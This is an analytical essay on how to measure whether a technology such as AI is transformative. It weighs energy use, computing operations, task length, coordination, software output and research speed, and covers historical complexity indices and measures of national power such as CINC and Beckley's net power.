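In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find sellers, compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

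Suppose a factory disturbs 100 neighbours, each of whom would pay £20 for quiet, and a silencer costs £1,000. Buying it would bring a net gain of £1,000. But if negotiating costs £15 per neighbour, the total of £1,500 exceeds that gain, so nobody starts. If software can negotiate for £1 per neighbour, the neighbours can get the silencer and still gain £900. The group's score on the coordination measure from earlier then rises from 0 to 0.9.

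A machine can also bargain in ways that people would find exhausting. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating with many owners at once in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. They also expect agents to make better matching systems practical. In one well-known method, applicants approach employers in order of preference, and each employer provisionally keeps its best candidates until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. This produces stable matches, but people have to rank all their options, which is tedious when there are thousands. An agent with data on its user's tastes could draft the ranking.

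Easier communication doesn't make people honest, though. A neighbour who pretends not to mind a noise can let others pay to stop it and still enjoy the quiet. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a similar problem affects even a single buyer and seller. If each keeps secret what the item is worth to them, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This is true even if bargaining takes no time, effort or money.

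This is why verification may matter more than negotiation. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research organisation Forethought proposes that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries that examine sensitive information without disclosing it more widely. Two hostile states might let such a system inspect their arsenals and report only whether each had kept to the agreed limit. Both would have to trust the system and whoever built it, which could be as hard as trusting each other. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* acknowledges that these tools could also do significant harm and calls speeding up their development in general "somewhat fraught".

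Widespread bargaining agents could also create new obstacles. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers might make their prices confusing to defeat software that compares them. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open.

None of this would noticeably change energy use. It could even reduce recorded output, if people stopped paying brokers for matches that software made free. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is more confident and writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. But nobody has measured how much it has improved a whole society's ability to reach and keep agreements. A test that requires a tenfold increase is also awkward here, because a group that already scores above 0.1 can't pass it, even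 by solving every problem perfectly.

### What AI has done so far

AI is already in use, so we can compare what it could do with what people have got from it. The verdicts below again use a threshold of ten times the earlier trend.

| Measure | Evidence | Kind of capacity | Passes now? | Who supplied the evidence | Could the verdict change within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Data centres use 0.7% of primary energy | Realised | No | Outside researchers | No |
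| Operations | AI chips' total power grew about 2.3-fold a year | Potential | Disputed | Outside researchers | Only if growth speeds up |
| Task length | Horizon of about a working week | Potential | Yes | METR, an outside evaluator | No, but reliability could |
| Research speed | Roughly doubled at one developer | Realised | No | Partly the developer itself | Yes |
| Coordination | Nobody has scored it | – | No data | – | Unlikely |
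| Software output | 30% more releases by users of AI tools | Realised | No | Outside researchers with Microsoft data | Unlikely |

AI easily counts as transformative on METR's task horizons, but these measure what one machine can do when somebody gives it a suitable task. AI does less well on the other measures because they track things that people have to build, buy or use.

#### Electricity and chips

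Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17% if the two estimates are comparable. Their share of the world's energy depends on whether losses in power stations and wires are counted. Sharma, in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, leaves them out and compares electricity directly with primary energy, which gives 0.24% for 2024. Gurses includes them and gives 0.7% for 2025, so the two shares differ mostly because of definition, not growth.

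Much of that electricity is not used for AI. Sharma assumes that machine learning took between 5% and 30% of data-centre computing in 2024. Even at 30%, machine learning would account for only about 0.2% of the world's energy on Gurses's broader count. If data centres' energy use kept growing by 17% a year, it would take more than 30 years to match the world's total energy use today. The International Energy Agency's main projection is 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies slower growth of about 14% a year from 2025.

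The computing power of AI chips has grown much faster than energy use. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, AI chips would pass the test after about six years, or around 2025, if the baseline is general-purpose computing, which grew 58% a year before 2007. They would take nearly ten years if the baseline also includes graphics chips and other specialised hardware, which raises its growth to about 82% a year. The second baseline seems fairer, since today's AI chips descend from graphics chips.

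A category that starts small can also grow quickly without changing the total much, and part of the AI boom has been a shift from one kind of computing to another. If data centres use 17% more electricity each year and get about 30% more operations from each joule, their total computing grows by roughly 50% a year. This is a rough estimate, but that growth is no faster than computing's growth before 2007.

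The number of chips measures potential capacity, because it includes chips that sit idle, wait for data or run programs nobody needs.

#### From code to software people use

Software development offers the clearest evidence on realised output, because developers leave records at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

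| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with no tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Proposals to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code would suggest that AI has already passed a tenfold test, but the improvement is a useful 30% when measured by finished releases. Releases increase less because people still have to review changes, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for users.

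Demirer and colleagues estimate how badly more code substitutes for this human effort. They find an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simple version with equal weights for the two,

output = (½*a*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *a* is the amount of code and *h* is the human effort spent on the next stage, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the human part hasn't changed.

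The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so developers who adopted the tools may have become busier even without them. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by testing whether non-AI coding tools appeared to have the same effect, and by comparing their results for the earliest AI tools with a field experiment. They couldn't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. A 2025 randomised trial they cite found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, although newer agents may well do better.

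Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

The effect on the whole economy depends on how many people use AI. If a third of developers adopted these tools and each released 30% more, total releases would rise by 10%. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Such surveys count a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its factory around AI, so they don't measure how much AI has changed each firm.

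Economists' forecasts vary as much as the stages of software production. Binder criticises a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade, because it in effect assumes that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. His own figure of a doubling every year assumes abilities that he says current systems are not close to having. The first figure is closer to what people have achieved with early AI, and the second to what they might do with much better AI.

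#### Faster research

The verdict on research speed is the most likely to change soon. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is well short of a factor of ten, but if it lasts, it changes a growth rate, and the effects accumulate.

Suppose that better algorithms normally make AI training three times as efficient each year, and that doubling the speed of research produces two years of this progress in one. Efficiency then rises ninefold a year. After about two years and one month, training is ten times as efficient as it would have been without the speed-up. Reaching the same tenfold gain takes seven years if research runs at 1.3 times its normal speed, and just over one year if it runs at 3 times.

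This is a best case, because researchers also need computers for their experiments, and faster thinking doesn't supply them. If past progress came mostly from larger experiments, doubling the speed of the other work would add much less. Recursive self-improvement could add to the speed-up. It would speed up over time if AI's abilities grew faster than the remaining problems got harder, and slow down if they didn't.

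The evidence also comes largely from companies with an interest in the answer. METR is independent, but it relied on access that Anthropic granted, and part of its analysis wasn't published. OpenAI itself produced the figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks. Outsiders can count chips or apps, but they can't easily check how long a secret research project would have taken without AI.

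## Can the measures be combined, and how should one choose?

With a single score for capacity, people wouldn't have to choose between energy, operations, time, coordination and output. If these always rose and fell together, any one of them could replace the others. The largest attempt to test whether features of societies rise and fall together uses Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record what they know about past societies.

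### One dimension of complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) records which polity held each of 30 places around the world at hundred-year intervals. A polity is any independent political unit, from a village to an empire. The records begin with early farming and end in 1900 at the latest. The team coded 51 variables, such as whether a society had professional soldiers or judges, and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money.

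They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures the most variation among societies. This sum captured 77.2% of the variation, compared with the 11% or so expected if the nine characteristics were unrelated. If every pair of characteristics had the same correlation, that share would imply a correlation of about 0.74. The same calculation gave 0.29 for the tasks in the research on group intelligence.

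Turchin and his co-authors had expected to need two components, one for size and hierarchy and one for everything else. To check whether the pattern also held across regions, they set aside one region at a time, used the remaining regions to work out how to predict each characteristic from the others, and tested the predictions on the region they had left out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score ranged from 0.08 for Southeast Asia to 0.91 for North America. The scores tended to be lowest in regions with few polities to predict.

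These results are good evidence that the features of premodern societies grew together. They are much weaker evidence that capacity has one dimension, because none of the nine characteristics measures energy, time or output, and four of them describe size or hierarchy.

Other studies agree, but they mostly use the same data. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted societies into clusters using the same 51 variables and largely replicated the earlier findings. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. A systematic error in how Seshat codes societies would affect every study that uses its data.

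### Size first, then writing and money

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, accept the calculation but ask what a single component leaves out. They give the example of a long wave on a graph, where a straight line along its length captures 98% of the variation in the points but misses every rise and fall.

The Seshat data contain a similar wave in the second component, which captures only 6.0% of the variation. Societies score high on it if their writing, texts and money are advanced for their size, and low if they are large but these are simple. As overall complexity increases, the average score falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and his co-authors infer that societies typically grew first, then improved their writing and money, and then grew again.

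Their explanation is that a state can grow only so far before it needs better ways to keep records. Japan's Kansai region was near the second turning point in about 400 CE. By 600 it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a formal law code, and its ruling clan controlled much more land.

The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is less universal than it sounds. Shin and colleagues mostly read it off graphs, and they describe the dataset as still quite small. It contains 285 polities, which Turchin's team counted as 414 societies because some appear in more than one century. The American regions don't follow the pattern well. Of the six in the sample, only Cuzco got past the second turning point, under the Incas, who kept records on knotted cords and had a very low score for writing and money.

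Societies also become more alike at the top of the scale, which may only mean that they have reached the highest values Seshat can record. Wolpert and Harper point out that in many regions the scores peaked hundreds or thousands of years ago. Because ancient empires can score close to the maximum, the scale can't show what coal or computers changed.

The 6% may matter more than the 77% for studying transformative change. Somebody who judged a society by its size alone would miss the middle stage, when writing and money were improving fastest.

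### Why measures that moved together can come apart

Seshat's correlations come from a wide range of societies, from farming villages to empires, so they may not hold among modern states. Similarly, taller children know more words between the ages of two and 16, because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height is almost useless as a guide to vocabulary among adults.

Shared limits can also keep measures correlated for a long time. Before industrialisation, big cities, armies and scribes all depended on surplus food from the land, so a society short of one was usually short of the others. Morris finds that the correlation weakened once societies had other sources of energy. In the leading region of the West, energy capture per person rose 2.5-fold during the 20th century, while the largest city grew fourfold, war-making capacity 50-fold and information technology 80-fold.

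Some combinations may be missing from history because the societies that tried them didn't last. Shin's team found no small societies with sophisticated information processing, and they suggest that a poor match between size and record-keeping might cause collapses. New technology can make such combinations workable. Iceland was near the first turning point in about 1000 CE. It now has only about 400,000 people, but its information systems are far better than those of any ancient empire.

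### How weights decide the verdict

Combining measures that diverge requires weights. Morris gives the four traits in his index of social development equal maximum scores. The society that does best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion. For example, Americans captured the most energy per person in 2000, which earned the West 250 points. The Japanese captured 45% as much, which earned the East 113 points. The four scores add up to at most 1,000 in 2000, though later societies can exceed that.

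Morris took the equal weights from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who in 1956 saw no obvious reason to favour any one trait. But traits with equal scores in 2000 must have had different scores in 1900 if they grew at different rates. The scores for 1900 in this table come from dividing 250 by Morris's growth figures.

| Trait in the West | Points in 1900 | Points in 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
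| Energy capture per person | 100 | 250 | 2.5-fold |
| Organisation (largest city) | 63 | 250 | 4-fold |
| War-making capacity | 5 | 250 | 50-fold |
| Information technology | 3 | 250 | 80-fold |
| Total | 171 | 1,000 | 5.9-fold |

Energy makes up 59% of the index's total in 1900 and even more in earlier periods, when the scores for war-making and information technology were close to zero. For most of history, then, the index largely measures energy, with city size added.

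The measured change in the West also depends on the base year. If the four traits had equal scores in 1900 instead, the total would have risen 34-fold by 2000. This is the same problem as with old and new prices. The 20th century would pass a simple tenfold test with weights from 1900 but fail it with weights from 2000, even before allowing for the earlier trend.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives a 14-fold rise whichever year is the base. But a score of zero on any trait makes the whole result zero, so a society that scored zero on information technology because it had no writing would appear to have no capacity at all. The United Nations moved its Human Development Index from an ordinary average to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high score in one area would no longer fully make up for a low one in another.

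The weights matter much less for Morris's question of when the West was ahead of the East. When he uses energy alone, the East still leads between about 550 and 1750 CE, and the West leads for most of the rest of the last 16,000 years. Pomeranz, a historian of China who reviewed the book that uses the index, was not persuaded by most of its key points. Still, the ranking looks fairly robust to the choice of traits. The size of the changes looks less robust, which matters because a definition of transformative change depends on size.

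### When did China overtake the United States?

Political scientists face the same choices when they compare countries. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, works out each country's share of the world total for six things:

- population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military spending
- military personnel

A country's score is the average of its six shares. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds about 0.09 to its score. On this index, China caught up with the United States around the turn of the century. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* takes this as a sign that the index overrates China or underrates the United States, because the US Navy was still operating in disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade later.

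Economic output gives at least two dates for China overtaking the United States, depending on how the two economies are compared. *Purchasing power parity* values goods at the same prices in both countries, so a haircut in Beijing counts as much as the same haircut in Boston. H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* notes that the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China had overtaken the United States on this basis. At market exchange rates, China is still behind. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends parity for comparing incomes per person and market rates for comparing geopolitical power. Using market rates to measure power makes sense for a country that has to buy oil or chips abroad, but less for one that pays its own soldiers and builds its own ships.

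Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that all such totals exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, policing and services, and only what remains is available for competing with other states. He estimates this net power by multiplying output by output per person:

net power = output × (output ÷ population) = output<sup>2</sup> ÷ population

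By Angus Maddison's estimates, China in 1870 produced nearly twice as much as Britain but only a sixth as much per person. Beckley's formula gives Britain about three times China's score, which fits the two wars Britain had recently won against China.

Under the formula, China would need about twice the output of the United States to overtake it, because China has about four times as many people. If the two countries' outputs were equal in 2014 and China's then grew two percentage points a year faster, China would reach that point around 2050.

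Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, built another multidimensional index and projected it under 29 scenarios. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them. All the scenarios come from the same model and nobody has shown that they are equally likely, so 26 in 29 shouldn't be read as the probability that this will happen.

| Measure | When China passes the United States |
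|---|---|
| CINC | Around the turn of the century |
| Output at purchasing power parity | By 2014 |
| Output at market exchange rates | Not yet |
| Moyer and colleagues' index | Most often in the early 2040s (forecast) |
| Beckley's net power | Not yet, and only when China's output is about twice as large |

Beckley found that his measure predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than totals do. He also found that it improves the statistical fit of most of the recent studies in leading journals that he re-examined. These results are a better reason for choosing a weighting than Naroll's, which was that he had no reason to prefer another.

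But a measure that works for great powers can give strange results for other countries. Beckley's formula makes Switzerland about eight times as powerful as India at market exchange rates, but puts India ahead at purchasing power parity. The formula also gives output per person the same weight as total output. A smaller weight would bring forward the date when China matches the United States. With half the weight on output per person, China would need only 1.6 times American output to do so.

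All these dates concern relative capacity. CINC scores add up to 1 across the world, so they would not change if an industrial revolution reached every country equally and multiplied each one's steel, energy and armies by ten. Conversely, the United States could fall to second place even as its absolute capacity grew. Its lower rank would matter for imposing a naval blockade, which a rival can resist, but not for developing a vaccine.

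### How a bottleneck changes the result

Adding scores together assumes that a gain in one area can make up for a lack in another, which is often false. Suppose a civilisation's computers become 100 times as powerful without using more electricity, and its energy supply stays the same. Its engineers can test far more bridge designs, but its steelworks can't make more steel.

How far one input can make up for another depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, which also appeared in the study of software developers. With equal weights, the combined result is

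result = (½*C*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*E*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *C* is compute and *E* is energy, and both start at 1. When *σ* is 1, *ρ* is zero and the formula has no direct value, but as *σ* approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, √(*CE*). When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the result is

1 ÷ (½ × 1/100 + ½) = 1.98

| How the inputs combine | *σ* | Compute rises 100-fold | Compute rises 100-fold and energy doubles |
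|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 50.5-fold | 51-fold |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 10-fold | 14-fold |
| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | No rise | 2-fold |

The same 100-fold rise in compute can therefore count as an enormous change or as no change. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited compute would only double the result. The calculation in that row is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work speeds up.

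The last column shows why a bottleneck is worth finding. After the rise in compute, doubling the energy supply adds only 1% to the result if compute and energy are perfect substitutes, but doubles it if they are needed in fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling energy almost doubles the result, whereas before compute rose it would have added only a third.

The weights also matter. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.9 would change the result from about twofold to 9.2-fold.

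Economists estimate the elasticity from what people do when one input becomes scarce or cheap, as Demirer and colleagues did for code and human effort, because it can't be worked out from the definitions of compute and energy. Such estimates are least reliable for very large changes, because the data rarely include anything like a 100-fold rise. Elasticity also tends to increase with time. A steelworks can't replace coal with compute this year, but in 20 years better computers might help its engineers design a furnace that needs less heat.

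In Morris's index, a point for information technology counts the same as a point for energy, so the traits are perfect substitutes. That is acceptable for summarising what happened, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a civilisation could do if only one trait improved.

### Every measure, any measure, or the right one?

One way to avoid weights is to call a development transformative only if it passes on every measure. The verdict then wouldn't depend on anyone's favourite measure. But most interesting cases fail this test, and comparing option sets by containment has the same weakness. None of the old or future technologies in the earlier tables passes on all five measures, and each new measure would make the test harder to pass.

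The rule that a pass on any one measure is enough can instead be too lenient. Somebody who looks at enough measures will find one that has risen tenfold, even if it is as trivial as the speed of tying shoelaces. Errors in the data make this worse. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, a technology with no effect has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The rule can also be too strict if the list of measures is incomplete. Nuclear weapons failed on all five measures because none of them was explosive power.

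It is better to choose a measure to suit the purpose, since people rarely want to know about capacity for its own sake. This still takes judgment, and even a measure that naturally suits its purpose has weaknesses.

#### Detecting distant civilisations

Energy use suits astronomers as a measure because telescopes might detect the waste heat. But it could underrate a very capable civilisation that uses little energy or is saving it for later.

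This objection isn't serious for planning a search, because astronomers have to look for what is visible. It matters more when they interpret a search that finds nothing. Such a search can rule out civilisations that release a lot of heat, but not highly capable ones that release little.

#### Judging welfare

None of the five capacity measures is a good guide to how well people live. The Human Development Index comes closer. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person at purchasing power parity.

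Like the coordination score, it cannot exceed 1, so a tenfold test suits it poorly. The test also suits life expectancy poorly, since nobody expects a rise from 73 years to 730. A more sensible test compares a change with earlier variation. On Muehlhauser's figures, the rise in life expectancy since industrialisation is roughly seven times the earlier range.

The index also uses national averages, which can rise while many people become worse off. Anyone judging welfare should therefore look at each part of the index separately, and at how it is distributed across the population.

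#### Foreseeing shifts of power

Beckley's net power seems the best choice here, because he has tested it on actual conflicts. But those conflicts involved established great powers, and the measure depends on output, which usually changes slowly. Kokotajlo's example of Cortés shows that control can change hands long before output changes.

Net power also treats each country as a single agent, so it could miss the shift of control from the public to its leaders that Dafoe describes. Anyone who wants early warning would also need to track specific abilities, such as whether one side could disable the other's weapons and how long its rivals would take to catch up. Nobody has tested a list of such abilities against 200 years of history, so such a list would rely much more on judgment than Beckley's formula does.

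#### Estimating long-run limits

Potential operations are a more useful measure than output for the distant future, because nobody can guess prices in a trillion years, while the laws of thermodynamics will probably still hold. Gurses's scale suits comparisons that far ahead.

One objection to measuring capacity by computation is that a civilisation may not want to compute. An upper limit doesn't depend on what the civilisation wants, but someone still has to choose which quantity to limit. Operations per second would help to estimate how many minds it could run on computers, but would be little help in estimating how many tonnes it could send to another star, which depends on energy. If rival groups waste most of their resources fighting each other, they will achieve far less than either limit allows.

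#### Choosing before seeing the result

Choosing a measure by its purpose also makes it easier to pick whichever one gives a convenient answer. The Belfer Center article uses China as an example. China wants other countries to treat it as a developing country in trade negotiations, and its income per person supports that claim. Its total income matters more for its influence in international institutions. Both figures are correct and each suits its purpose, but a government can switch between them to suit its interests.

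A partial remedy is to name the measure, the factor by which it must change and the period before the data are available, along with a second measure that could give a different verdict. In 2026, a forecaster who expects AI to be transformative could commit to energy use, output or task length as the measure, then check the result in 2036. If the chosen measure changes by the required factor and the second doesn't, readers can at least see how much the verdict depends on the choice of measure.
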